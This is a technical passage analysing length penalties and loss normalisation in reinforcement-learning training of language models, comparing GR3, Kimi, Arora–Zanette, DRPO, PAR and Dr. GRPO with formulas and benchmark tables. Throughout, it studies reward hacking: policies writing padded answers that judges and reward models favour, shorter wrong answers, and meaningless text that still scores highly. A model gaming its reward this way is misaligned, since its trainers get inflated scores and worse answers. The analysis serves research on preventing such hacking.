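| 90, 100, 110 | +0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0.955, 0.900, 0.845 | 0.771, 0.752, 0.734 |
| 9,000, 10,000, 11,000 | +0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0.955, 0.900, 0.845 | 0.771, 0.752, 0.734 |
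| 9,990, 10,000, 10,010 | +0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0.955, 0.900, 0.845 | 0.7521, 0.7519, 0.7517 |

Multiplying every length by 100 doesn't change the result of any of the three formulas, but this alone doesn't make responses longer. All three favour the shorter of two correct answers, so they push length down when correctness doesn't depend on length. By the covariance rule, mean length rises only if longer responses in the group tend to get more total reward.

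Mean length can rise despite the penalty. Suppose the 9,000-token answer is wrong and the two longer ones are right. With a penalty weight of 1, the total Kimi rewards are 0, 1 and 0.5, so the longer answers earn more on average and mean length goes up. The same would happen at 90, 100 and 110 tokens. The penalty gets no stronger as the whole group gets longer, so it sets no ceiling on length. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) deliberately reverses the sign when too few answers in a group are correct, so that longer reasoning is rewarded. Under such a rule, the 11,000-token answer would score highest in its group.

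These formulas don't set a floor either. In *Think When You Need*, Yang, Lin and Yu (2025) compare the responses in a group pair by pair. On mathematics, a correct response gains $\alpha$ points for each wrong sibling, and the shorter of two correct responses gains one point from the longer. Only the order of the lengths matters, so the rewards would be the same in all three rows of the table. When they applied a similar scheme to general instructions, with a language model judging quality, the chain of reasoning shrank almost to nothing. Without the length comparison, it stayed at about 1,000 characters for the smaller model and 1,500 for the larger. The judge still rated the shorter-reasoning models about as good or better, so the long reasoning may have been useless on those prompts. But even if some of it had been needed, the length reward would still have favoured the shortest response,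 and only the quality comparison could have offset that.

### An incentive to be short and wrong

The Kimi length reward is a separate term in a sum. Li and colleagues show what this does to the advantage. Write $R$ for the task reward, $S$ for a length score that is higher for shorter responses, and $w$ for its weight. After subtracting the group mean,

$$(R + wS) - \overline{(R + wS)} = (R - \bar R) + w\,(S - \bar S)$$

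The last term doesn't contain $R$, so a policy can gain by writing shorter, worse answers, as it did when Li and colleagues added a length penalty to the task reward.

The Kimi rule for wrong answers only partly prevents this. If three answers of 9,000, 10,000 and 11,000 tokens are all wrong, their rewards are 0, 0 and $-0.5w$. Subtracting the mean gives the two shorter answers a positive advantage, so the policy learns to give shorter wrong answers on prompts it never solves. With GRPO, a small weight $w$ doesn't weaken this effect, because dividing by the standard deviation turns the advantages into +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41 whatever the weight.

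Multiplying avoids the problem. For a product, the same calculation gives

$$RS - \overline{RS} = R\,(S - \bar S) + \bar S\,(R - \bar R) - \mathrm{Cov}(R, S)$$

Now $R$ multiplies the length term, so the term is zero for a wrong answer. With rewards of 0 and 1, this is equivalent to penalising only correct answers for length, as Arora and Zanette do. The product also works for graded scores, where no response is simply "correct", and Li and colleagues use it in chat training as well. Rewards must never be negative, because the smaller factor given to a longer response would bring a score of −2 closer to zero, and a bad response would lose less by being longer.

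### Small differences on easy prompts

When a prompt is easy for a model, it tends to answer similarly each time, so the lengths in the group are close together. Arora and Zanette's formula divides by the spread of these lengths, so in the table's last row, 10 extra tokens in 10,000 lower an answer's reward as much as 1,000 extra tokens do in the row above. The Kimi formula divides by the gap between the longest and shortest responses, which has the same effect. GR3 divides by the average length, so its rewards barely differ in the last row.

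Li and colleagues argue that dividing by the spread makes a policy cut its reasoning too far on easy prompts while barely shortening long answers on hard ones. They show an answer from a model they trained with the Arora–Zanette penalty for 800 steps. When asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, the model wrote a single garbled line of working and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

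The spread of lengths is probably only part of the explanation. The S-shaped function keeps the total penalty below $\alpha$, so only the penalty per token can become very large. And by the covariance rule, the mean length of a group can't change much in one step when its answers are almost equally long.

Arora and Zanette had already identified another cause, GRPO's division of the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose every answer to a prompt is correct and the rewards spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1. Their mean is $1 - \alpha/2$ and their standard deviation is $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$, so the shortest answer gets an advantage of

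$$\frac{1 - (1 - \alpha/2)}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3}$$

This division cancels out the strength of the penalty. In their experiment, it made responses shrink quickly and accuracy fall sharply, so they use a leave-one-out baseline instead, which only subtracts.

Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the length pressure depend on how many answers are correct. With $\alpha = 0.01$, three correct answers from the first row of the table get advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. If the group also contains three wrong answers, the correct ones get 1.005, 1.000 and 0.995. The gap between the shortest and longest correct answer is then about 220 times smaller, because the standard deviation comes mostly from the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. A tiny penalty therefore has its full effect on prompts the policy always solves and almost no effect on the others. This would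 produce the same pattern that Li and colleagues attribute to the spread of lengths.

### Correct answers with negative advantages

When every answer in a group is correct, their rewards differ only because of the length penalty. Since advantages sum to zero, some correct answers get negative advantages unless all the rewards are equal. Li and colleagues show that for a small $\alpha$, the GR3 advantage is proportional to $-(L_i - \bar L)$. Making $\alpha$ smaller shrinks the rewards' differences from the group mean without changing their signs, and GRPO then restores their size when it divides by the standard deviation. In the first row of the table, even the answer of exactly average length falls slightly below the mean reward, at 0.7519 against 0.7522, because the GR3 factor is a convex function of length.

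It is debatable how much harm this does. If all the answers are equally good, a length penalty is supposed to make the longer ones less likely. It does harm when the longer answers contain habits, such as checking a result, that the policy needs on harder prompts. As a precaution, Li and colleagues discard groups in which every answer gets the highest reward.

In mixed groups, the effect depends on how many answers are correct. If 15 of 16 answers are correct and most are about average length, then with $\alpha = 0.33$ a correct answer gets a negative GR3 advantage once it is about 27 per cent longer than the average. If only half are correct, the answer must be about five times as long as the average. With this in mind, Li and colleagues run a short trial at the start of training and choose the largest $\alpha$ at which a correct answer of average length keeps a non-negative advantage in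 nearly every group, for example 99.9 per cent of them. For mathematics this gave 0.33.

*DRPO* presents these sign changes as the main reason length penalties reduce accuracy. Its example is a group of six answers, three of them correct, with lengths of 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens. After a penalty, the correct answers get rewards of 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, and the advantage of the 4,000-token answer drops from 1 to −0.17. These rewards come from Arora and Zanette's formula, but with $\alpha = 1$, which the formula excludes. At 0.4, the highest value Arora and Zanette tried, the 4,000-token answer would get a reward of 0.68 against a group average of 0.40, so its advantage would stay positive. At moderate strengths, sign changes mostly affect prompts that the policy already solves most of the time.

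*DRPO* remedies this by comparing the lengths of correct answers only with each other. Every correct answer gets a positive weight, and shorter ones get a larger weight, so none is discouraged for its length. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this cut the length of answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, by 77 per cent and reduced performance by 1.1 per cent. The closest rival method cut length by 68 per cent and reduced performance by 4.3 per cent.

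### The penalties in training

Li and colleagues compared several methods after 800 training steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They tested on AIME24, which has 30 problems from a hard 2024 American competition, and on MATH500, which has 500 mostly easier problems. In the truncation runs, a correct answer earned no reward if it exceeded a fixed number of tokens.

| Method | AIME24 score | AIME24 tokens | MATH500 score | MATH500 tokens |
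|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Truncation at 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Truncation at 8,000 tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| Arora–Zanette, α = 0.01 | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| Arora–Zanette, α = 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
| GR3 | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

GR3 has the highest score on both tests and uses less than half as many tokens as plain GRPO on MATH500. Its three-point lead on AIME24 is only about one problem out of 30, but GR3 also beats GRPO with a 7-billion-parameter model, by 60.1 to 57.1 on AIME24 and 94.0 to 92.1 on MATH500. Li and colleagues suggest that shorter answers concentrate the learning signal on the steps that matter, though the scores alone can't confirm this.

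The Arora–Zanette penalty does badly on MATH500 but holds up on AIME24. Li and colleagues, who were testing a rival method, say that all their experiments used the standard GRPO advantage. Unlike the original set-up, this includes the division that Arora and Zanette warn against. The results are largely consistent with that warning. A twentyfold difference in $\alpha$ barely changes the length of MATH500 answers, and accuracy falls on the easier test, where groups with only correct answers are more common. The penalty's strength still made some difference, since the two scores were 76.0 and 60.5.

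Training time differs too. Arora and Zanette trained for only 100 steps, which is too few to rule out a slow decline over 800. With $\alpha = 0.1$, their 7-billion-parameter model's responses shortened from about 4,000 to 2,800 tokens on MATH500, and accuracy fell by 1 per cent. With $\alpha = 0.2$, responses shortened from about 14,000 to 9,000 tokens on AIME24, and accuracy fell by 2 per cent. With $\alpha = 0.4$, responses shrank so fast that accuracy fell further.

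In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), another group with a rival method, found no collapse. They trained on GSM8K and also used a leave-one-out baseline without GRPO's division. The Arora–Zanette penalty raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on MATH500 from 82.9 to 83.2 per cent and cut its answers from 5,446 to 3,641 tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 1.7 points on MATH500 and 6 on the harder AIME24, whereas Li and colleagues found the larger loss on the easier test. These results suggest that the collapse on MATH500 comes less from the penalty itself than from combining it with GRPO's division and a long training run. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time at 800 steps.

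Li and colleagues also tried the Kimi penalty, but training collapsed and they left out the results. They blame the additive form, which still penalises wrong answers for length. The Kimi team's own method differs from GRPO because it subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, and it starts the penalty late. Either difference could explain why the penalty worked for the Kimi team.

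The Kimi team applied the penalty in a second round of training, meant to turn a long-reasoning model into a short-reasoning one. The resulting model scored 60.8 on AIME 2024 with an average of 3,272 tokens, compared with 77.5 for the long-reasoning model. According to *Kimi k1.5*, this method used tokens more efficiently than the alternatives the team tried, such as averaging the weights of a long-reasoning and a short-reasoning model. However, the second round also sharply lowered the fixed cutoff on response length, so the score doesn't show what the group-relative penalty achieves alone.

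### Fixed cutoffs and budgets that adapt

A fixed penalty would remove scale blindness. Suppose every 1,000 tokens reduced the reward by 0.1 points. A group of answers around 10,000 tokens long would then be under far more pressure to shorten than a group around 100. But a correct 10,000-token answer would earn nothing, the same as an empty wrong answer, even if the problem can't be solved in fewer tokens. Arora and Zanette normalise lengths separately for each prompt to avoid this. Li and colleagues add that the right length shifts during training, so a constant that suits the policy at the start may not suit it later. In their plain-language summary for the machine learning conference ICML, they describe GR3 as giving harder problems more room for reasoning.

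The truncation results support them. Compared with plain GRPO, the 4,000-token cutoff lowered the score by 8.5 points on AIME24 but by only 0.7 on MATH500, where most answers fit within the limit. The AIME24 score of 32.5 is still above the untrained model's 30.0, and the answers are about a fifth as long.

Other results with fixed limits are less discouraging. Li and colleagues also tested a released 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with DLER, another method that penalises answers beyond a fixed length. It scored 34.3 on AIME24 with 3,839 tokens, while GR3 scored 45.2 with 8,381 tokens at the end of training. But on AMC23, an easier competition, DLER scored 82.1 against GR3's 81.6, with far fewer tokens. The two models were trained differently, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

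In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) limited samples to 8,000 or 4,000 tokens while training a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. Its AIME24 score hardly changed, from 40.3 to 40.2 and 40.1, but its answers didn't become much shorter, falling from 9,588 tokens to 9,022 and 8,821. Mu and colleagues also chose checkpoints that lost at most one point on validation problems, which would have excluded any large drop.

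Nearly every training run cuts off responses at a fixed length, and an unfinished answer usually counts as wrong. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) warns that models trained with a shorter limit may learn to produce shorter outputs regardless of the length reward. This could have affected the GR3 experiments, which capped training samples at 16,384 tokens. The untrained model averaged 16,531 tokens on AIME24 under a higher test limit. Plain GRPO, with no length penalty, lowered that average to 13,054 but raised the average on MATH500, where the cap mattered less, from 5,399 to 7,138. The cap may therefore explain some of the shortening on AIME24 that might otherwise be attributed to a length penalty.

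Ling and colleagues object to group-relative budgets from the other side. A relative penalty doesn't punish a hard prompt for needing 10,000 tokens, but it still presses each answer to be shorter than its siblings, just as strongly as on an easy prompt. They would rather have less pressure on long answers, and give a correct answer of $L$ tokens the reward

$$1 + \frac{\alpha}{L^{\gamma}}$$

With $\alpha = 4$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the reward differs by 0.040 between 90 and 110 tokens, and by 0.004 between 9,000 and 11,000. Although this reward depends on absolute length, it would do even less than a relative penalty to stop long answers from getting longer.

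With this reward, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.7 on AIME24 with 9,056 tokens, compared with 48.7 and 9,721 tokens for the Arora–Zanette penalty. On MATH500 it scored 91.3 against 90.7, again with fewer tokens. The advantage of this approach depends on leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would enlarge the 0.004 to the same size as the 0.040 when every answer is correct.

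### Accuracy conditions and bounds

Several variants from 2025 and 2026 encourage shorter answers only where the policy is accurate enough. Mu and colleagues reward answers for being shorter than the group average only if the share of correct answers in the group reaches a threshold. They divide the difference from the average length by a constant instead of the spread, and clip the result at both ends. A ten-token difference therefore has little effect in any group, and an extreme length can't dominate. The method is meant to exploit groups with only correct answers, which GR3 discards. Combined with a 4,000-token limit, it shortened answers by 20 per cent on average over four tests and lowered the average score from 62.8 to 60.8. The limit alone shortened answers by 7.6 per cent and lowered the score by 0.3 points.

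*GTPO and GRPO-S* (2025) decides which answers to penalise for length based on how many in the group are correct. If most are correct, it penalises long correct answers. Otherwise it penalises long wrong ones, though the length penalty can be omitted on the hardest questions.

*Learning When to Stop* centres its length penalty on zero, so the policy can raise a group's total reward only by becoming more accurate. A short answer therefore can't offset a wrong one in the total. But as in the toy problem, the policy changes even when the total stays constant, and shorter correct answers become more likely.

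Yang, Lin and Yu choose the size of their rewards so that no correct answer ranks below a wrong one. In a group of $N$ responses, a correct answer could lose up to $N-2$ length comparisons and still beat one wrong response, so they require $\alpha > (N-2)/2$. For eight responses the bound is 3, and they use 5. They also add one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each group, so that every group compares correct answers with wrong ones. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, their method shortened answers by an average of 30 per cent over five mathematics tests, while accuracy rose from 49.4 to 49.8 per cent.

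In *ERR+*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure each response's distance from the group's average length in standard deviations, then use a function to keep the score between −1 and 1. As in the Kimi reward, a wrong answer can lose points for length but can't gain any. They argue that this bound protects the other scores when one response runs to the token limit. This protection is limited because the long response also inflates the standard deviation. In a group with responses of 900, 1,000, 1,100 and 16,384 tokens, the scores of the 900- and 1,100-token responses differ by 0.014 under their formula and by 0.013 under Kimi's.

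Their evidence on timing is more useful. They first train with a reward for correct answers in which the model's uncertainty about the next token drops, and add the length score only in a second phase. Average accuracy was 68.4 per cent with this order, compared with 62.6 per cent when they applied both rewards from the start. At the beginning of training, the two rewards pushed the parameters in partly opposite directions, but this conflict had almost disappeared by the end of the first phase. The result concerns their particular first-phase reward, but it agrees with the Kimi team's experience that a length penalty does less harm once the policy has learned to solve the problems.

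## Chat training with a reward model: how length doubles

A reward model can give a response a higher reward simply for being longer, unlike a program that checks a mathematics answer, which returns the same reward however long the answer is. Li and colleagues also tested their length penalty, GR3, on chat models. In those experiments, plain GRPO with a reward model roughly doubled response length.

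### The experiment

Li and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, open models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, with their reasoning mode turned off. They took prompts from a public collection of human comparisons between chatbots and scored the responses with Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model. They trained for 400 steps with groups of eight responses, a limit of 4,096 tokens per response and a weak KL term.

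Each response goes through two comparisons before it affects the policy. The first subtracts the reward model's score for a reference answer to the same prompt and passes the difference through the S-shaped sigmoid function:

$$R(x, y) = \sigma\big(r(x, y) - r(x, y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

GRPO then compares the result with the rest of the group as usual.

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard score | Arena-Hard tokens | AlpacaEval score | AlpacaEval tokens |
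|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| 4B | GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| 4B | GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| 8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| 8B | GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| 8B | GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

On both tests, a language model judges the answers in pairwise comparisons. Under plain GRPO, the 8B model's average answer on Arena-Hard grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens while its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. Length increased throughout the run, so more training might have lengthened the answers further. With GR3, length rose and then fell, and the model finished with a score of 92.8 and answers averaging 1,178 tokens.

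### Why neither comparison stops the growth

Subtracting the reference answer's score shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt equally, and the sigmoid pushes high scores closer together without changing their order. If the reward model scores the longer of two equally good responses higher, the longer one still gets the higher reward, and subtracting the group mean doesn't change that order. By the covariance rule from the toy problem, length keeps growing as long as the longer responses in a group tend to get more reward.

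The sigmoid does little to slow the growth once the policy is far ahead of the reference, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Suppose four responses score 5, 5.5, 6 and 6.5 points above the reference. Their rewards all lie between 0.993 and 0.999, with a standard deviation about 60 times smaller than for four responses that score 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 points above it. After the division, the advantages run from −1.53 to +1.11 in the first group and from −1.41 to +1.26 in the second, so the policy learns about as much from the tiny differences as from the large ones. The toy problem had the same outcome when the judge returned a graded probability of beating the 500-token answer.

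### What the extra tokens were worth

For the 4B model, plain GRPO raised the Arena-Hard score by 19.2 points and lowered the AlpacaEval score by 6.2. Li and colleagues use the Arena-Hard judge's choices without adjusting for length, but for AlpacaEval they report a length-controlled win rate. This rate uses a statistical model of the judge's choices to estimate how often a response would win if both responses were equally long.

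A policy that gives better answers should do better on both tests. One that mostly writes longer answers can still gain on Arena-Hard, because language-model judges also tend to favour long answers, but AlpacaEval's length correction removes that advantage. The split between the two scores therefore points to length hacking. The 4B model's AlpacaEval answers became 2.7 times as long, and after the correction they did worse than its answers from before training.

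The split doesn't prove the point on its own, because the two tests use different prompts and the length correction is less certain when lengths differ this much. The comparison with GR3 is stronger evidence. With the same reward model and prompts as plain GRPO, GR3 scored 85.9 on Arena-Hard with answers of 1,377 tokens. Plain GRPO's answers were about 1,000 tokens longer and scored no better, even without a correction for length.

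The 8B model is a milder case. Its answers doubled in length under plain GRPO, but its length-controlled score also rose, from 50.2 to 53.5. GR3 scored higher still, with answers slightly shorter than before training.

### A penalty 250 times weaker

For chat, Li and colleagues set GR3's penalty weight $\alpha$ to 0.00133 instead of the 0.33 they used for mathematics. With this value, a response twice as long as the group's average gets only about 0.13 per cent less reward than an equally good one of average length.

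Such a weak penalty can work because the differences in reward are also small. The rewards for a right and a wrong mathematics answer differ by 1, while those for two chat responses may differ by less than 0.01 after the sigmoid. Since the sigmoid never exceeds 1, once a response scores far enough above the reference, no further improvement can offset the penalty for doubling its length from the average. This happens at only 1.4 points above the reference with $\alpha = 0.33$, and at about 6.6 points with $\alpha = 0.00133$.

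Below that point, the further ahead of the reference a response already is, the more reward it needs to offset extra length. With the chat penalty, a response level with the reference needs only 0.003 more points from the reward model to offset a doubling in length. A response 4 points ahead needs 0.08 more, and one 6 points ahead needs 0.77 more. A penalty that hardly matters at first can therefore outweigh the extra points the reward model gives longer responses later in training.

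Length under GR3 rose and then fell. Li and colleagues say that the method first secures better answers and then removes what is redundant. The calculation suggests that the saturating sigmoid may contribute to this pattern, though how soon it does so depends on the scale of the reward model's scores.

They also tried penalising only the responses whose reward exceeded a threshold. At every threshold they tested, the policy earned less task reward than under plain GRPO, and its responses became shorter than the original model's.

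### Saturation as a safeguard

Li and colleagues took the sigmoid from *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, where Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call it Preference as Reward, or PAR. Fu and colleagues want the reward to saturate because they consider very high reward-model scores untrustworthy. The sigmoid is steepest when a response scores the same as the reference, which is roughly where training starts, and it flattens as the score rises, so the policy can gain little from extreme scores.

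They also want to protect PPO's critic from very large rewards, which make its predictions less accurate. An unstable critic produces unstable advantages. Their theorem limits the variance of the total reward to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the factor that discounts later rewards. With their value of 0.999, the limit is a million, which is too loose to justify the sigmoid, so the evidence for it has to come from the experiments.

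The main experiment used PPO to train the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma2 on about 33,000 examples. The reward model picked the preferred response in about 70 per cent of test pairs. The table compares the trained policies with their starting model on AlpacaEval, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

| Reward used in training | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 899 |
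| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| ODIN, a score trained not to depend on length | 0.0% | 3,672 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid, with a stricter reference | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

With the raw score, the reward kept rising while the win rate fell almost to zero. Fu and colleagues show one response that was a meaningless string of technical and aerospace terms. Another was supposed to compare the price of a trip to the Caribbean with one to Las Vegas, but described Caribbean beaches and resorts at length.

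Within a single test, the logarithmic version did better than the starting model on uncorrected win rate, at 53.8 per cent, but slightly worse on length-controlled win rate. ODIN's result is more surprising, because its score was meant to be independent of length but led to the longest responses of all.

PAR is not the only thing keeping responses short, because Fu and colleagues' version of PPO also penalizes response length. But that penalty did not prevent the collapse when the policy was trained on the raw score. In a second pass over the training data, the win rate of the policy trained on the rescaled score declined, while PAR's held steady.

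PAR's reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a response beats the reference, so Fu and colleagues could compare it with the judge's verdicts. The two agreed fairly well up to about 0.8. Above that, higher estimates predicted wins poorly. An estimate of 0.8 corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference, where the sigmoid still has 64 per cent of its maximum slope. Training therefore still rewards the policy considerably for raising its score after the score has become unreliable. Fu and colleagues leave open how quickly the reward should rise and level off.

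PAR helped less under GRPO, the algorithm that Li and colleagues use. With Llama3.1-8B and the raw score, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 while the reward kept rising. With PAR, the win rate still fell, but it ended near 0.62. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the win rate did not collapse with or without PAR, and the raw score did slightly better, at 0.84 against 0.81 for PAR.

Fu and colleagues think PAR matters less here because GRPO has no critic to destabilise. Another possible reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, which enlarges differences that the sigmoid has shrunk. Their PPO also normalises advantages, but over a whole batch, so prompts with saturated rewards still count less than others.

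The experiments covered only dialogue, and PAR barely improved the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit was keeping the win rate high for longer, which gave a trainer more time to stop before the policy got worse. On several models, Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, did as well or better.

### Dividing the loss by response length

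Length can also grow because GRPO's original loss divides by response length, which weakens the penalty on long wrong answers. Liu and colleagues point out that the same division makes short right answers gain more per token than long ones. Mu and colleagues infer that training only on right answers should shorten responses and training only on wrong ones should lengthen them. *RL in Name Only* (2025) compares two versions of supervised fine-tuning and finds that training on both right and wrong answers produces longer outputs than training on right answers alone.

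The division also makes the baseline matter. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, shows that a baseline changes the average update once the loss divides each response's contribution by its length $L$. With a baseline $b$, the average update becomes

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{R}{L}\right] - b\,\nabla\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{L}\right]$$

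If rewards are 0 or 1, the first term favours short correct answers. The baseline $b$ is meant only to reduce noise, but when it is positive, the second term favours longer responses of every kind because it lowers the average of $1/L$.

The covariance rule shows which effect wins. In the idealised update from the toy problem, dividing the advantage $A$ by length changes the mean length by

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[L] \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(L, \frac{A}{L}\right) = -\eta\,\mathbb{E}[L]\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{A}{L}\right]$$

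because advantages average to zero. If right and wrong answers have the same distribution of lengths, the average of $A/L$ is zero too. Wrong answers then get longer, right answers get shorter, and the overall mean stays where it is.

Mean length can rise when some wrong answers are very short. Suppose a group has answers of 100, 1,000, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, and only the two 1,000-token answers are right. The advantages are −1, +1, +1 and −1. Without the division by length, the covariance between length and advantage is −275, so responses get shorter, mainly because the longest answer is wrong. With the division, each token in the wrong 100-token answer counts 30 times as much as each token in the 3,000-token one, and the mean length rises. Groups like this are plausible early in training, when a model sometimes guesses without working through the problem.

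Dividing by length can also favour shorter outputs. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) reports that, for a model that finds objects in images, shorter outputs were more likely to have positive advantages at the start of training, and dividing by length then pushed the model to list fewer objects.

Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of the response's length. With a constant of 3,000, an advantage of −1 becomes −1/3,000 per token, whether the answer has 100 tokens or 1,000. This restores the ordinary policy gradient.

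Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics. Responses got longer under both methods as the reward rose. Once the reward began to level off, they kept getting longer only under GRPO. On the test problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's. The experiment supports their explanation, but Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

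### Whether any weighting is neutral

Another common choice is to divide the whole group's loss by its total number of tokens. Every token then has the same weight within the group, so long responses have more influence than short ones. If a group has three right answers of 500 tokens each and one wrong answer of 4,000, the wrong answer has 73 per cent of the tokens, and the average advantage per token is −1.10, although most answers are right.

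*QLPO* (2026) reports that in such a case the update can also make short responses less likely, which worsens length growth. It reports this behaviour with GFPO, which trains on only the shortest responses sampled. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) finds neither of the two divisions fully satisfactory, because dividing by the total number of tokens lets the balance between right and wrong answers depend on their lengths, while dividing by each response's own length gives a 100-token and a 4,000-token response equal weight.

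In July 2026, Ding and colleagues objected more broadly, arguing that no length weighting meets all their criteria. According to Schwab, they ask whether a weighting can give the correct gradient and also be neutral towards length. Dr. GRPO's constant gives the correct gradient, but a 4,000-token response contributes 40 times as many terms to the update as a 100-token one, and making the two contribute equally changes the gradient.

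Schwab points out that an incorrect gradient may still improve the policy, but gives a counterexample in which it does not. The policy gives a wrong 100-token answer 10 per cent of the time, a right one-token answer 10 per cent of the time and a right 100-token answer 80 per cent of the time. Dividing by length strengthens the one-token answer so much that it takes probability mostly from the other right answer, and the chance of a wrong answer goes up.

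For these probabilities, this happens only if the short correct answer is at most 1/33 as long as the others. In another simulation, dividing by length reduced the average reward at first, but the policy later overtook the one trained without the division. Schwab analyses training with one response per prompt, but the counterexample has only one prompt, so it also applies to a group whose rewards are centred on their mean.

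### Telling a loss effect from a reward effect

*What Broke & Why* recommends Dr. GRPO when responses get longer while accuracy stays flat. This is reasonable advice if a program checks the answers. With a reward model, the same symptom could occur because the model gives longer responses higher scores.

A trainer can use the training records to distinguish growth caused by the reward from growth caused by dividing by length. If the covariance between length and advantage is positive within groups, the reward favours longer responses, and length would grow even with a constant divisor. If this covariance is zero or negative and the average of $A/L$ is negative, the growth comes from dividing by length. Tracking high-scoring and low-scoring responses separately also helps, because dividing by length mostly lengthens the low-scoring ones, whereas a reward that favours length lengthens the high-scoring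 ones too.

These calculations assume small, idealised updates, so changing one component at a time is a better test. *Unlocking the Critic* changes only the reward. In the 2026 experiments, a learned score tended to be lower for long responses, and a correction removed this tendency to varying degrees. As the correction got stronger, the change in response length went from −35.2 per cent to −4.2, +12.8 and +33.6 per cent.

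The full correction probably went too far. Wrong answers in these experiments tended to be long, so part of the link between length and score reflected correctness, and removing the whole link would give long wrong answers too much credit. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, the correlation between score and length was still −0.43, which is better evidence of a bias towards short responses.

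*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also warns against judging a correction by its effect on all responses pooled, since training and selection compare responses to the same prompt. It adds that removing a preference for length can shift the pressure to other biases correlated with it. A model whose responses have stopped growing may therefore still be hacking its reward in another way.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models with GRPO but divided the loss by the group's total number of tokens, so tokens in long responses counted as much as tokens in short ones. On general chat prompts, a reward model scored each response from −5 to 5. The final answers still became needlessly long, without a matching increase in the reasoning that preceded them. Dividing by each response's own length can't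 have caused this growth, so the reward model is the more likely cause.

One remedy penalizes length using fixed limits. An answer loses reward once it exceeds 1,024 tokens, and the penalty reaches its maximum at 4,096. A second penalty begins when the answer is more than 512 tokens longer than the reasoning. Unlike GR3, these penalties still apply when every response in the group is equally long.

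A reward model that doubles response length in one experiment may not do so in another. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and chat. With the Skywork model that Li and colleagues used, the average response over all tests shrank from 1,064 to 845 tokens. With GPT-5 as the judge, it grew to 1,462. Because these averages combine such different tasks, they don't show what happened to chat responses alone.

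The reward is also the more likely cause in Li and colleagues' own chat experiment. The GRPO objective they print doesn't divide by response length. However, Liu and colleagues found that division in the PPO code of veRL, the software Li and colleagues used, and Li and colleagues don't say in the GR3 paper which version of the loss their runs used. GR3's success doesn't show which cause is responsible, because a length penalty in the reward would counteract growth from either. Repeating the plain GRPO run with the same reward and a constant divisor would test this directly. If responses still doubled in length, dividing by length could not be the cause.

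## When every response in the group scores the same

A reward model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, but a program that checks answers often does. If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero. Sampling such a group takes as much compute as sampling any other, but its rewards don't change the policy.

A KL term still updates the policy when every response in a group scores the same. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. In GRPO training on these problems, the KL term dominated the updates, so training mostly kept the policy close to the reference model.

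### How often it happens

Suppose the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$ and the trainer samples $G$ answers independently. All of them are right with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the chance of a zero-signal group is

$$D(p, G) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For $p = 0.25$ and $G = 4$ this is 0.004 + 0.316 = 0.32. With eight answers it drops to 0.10.

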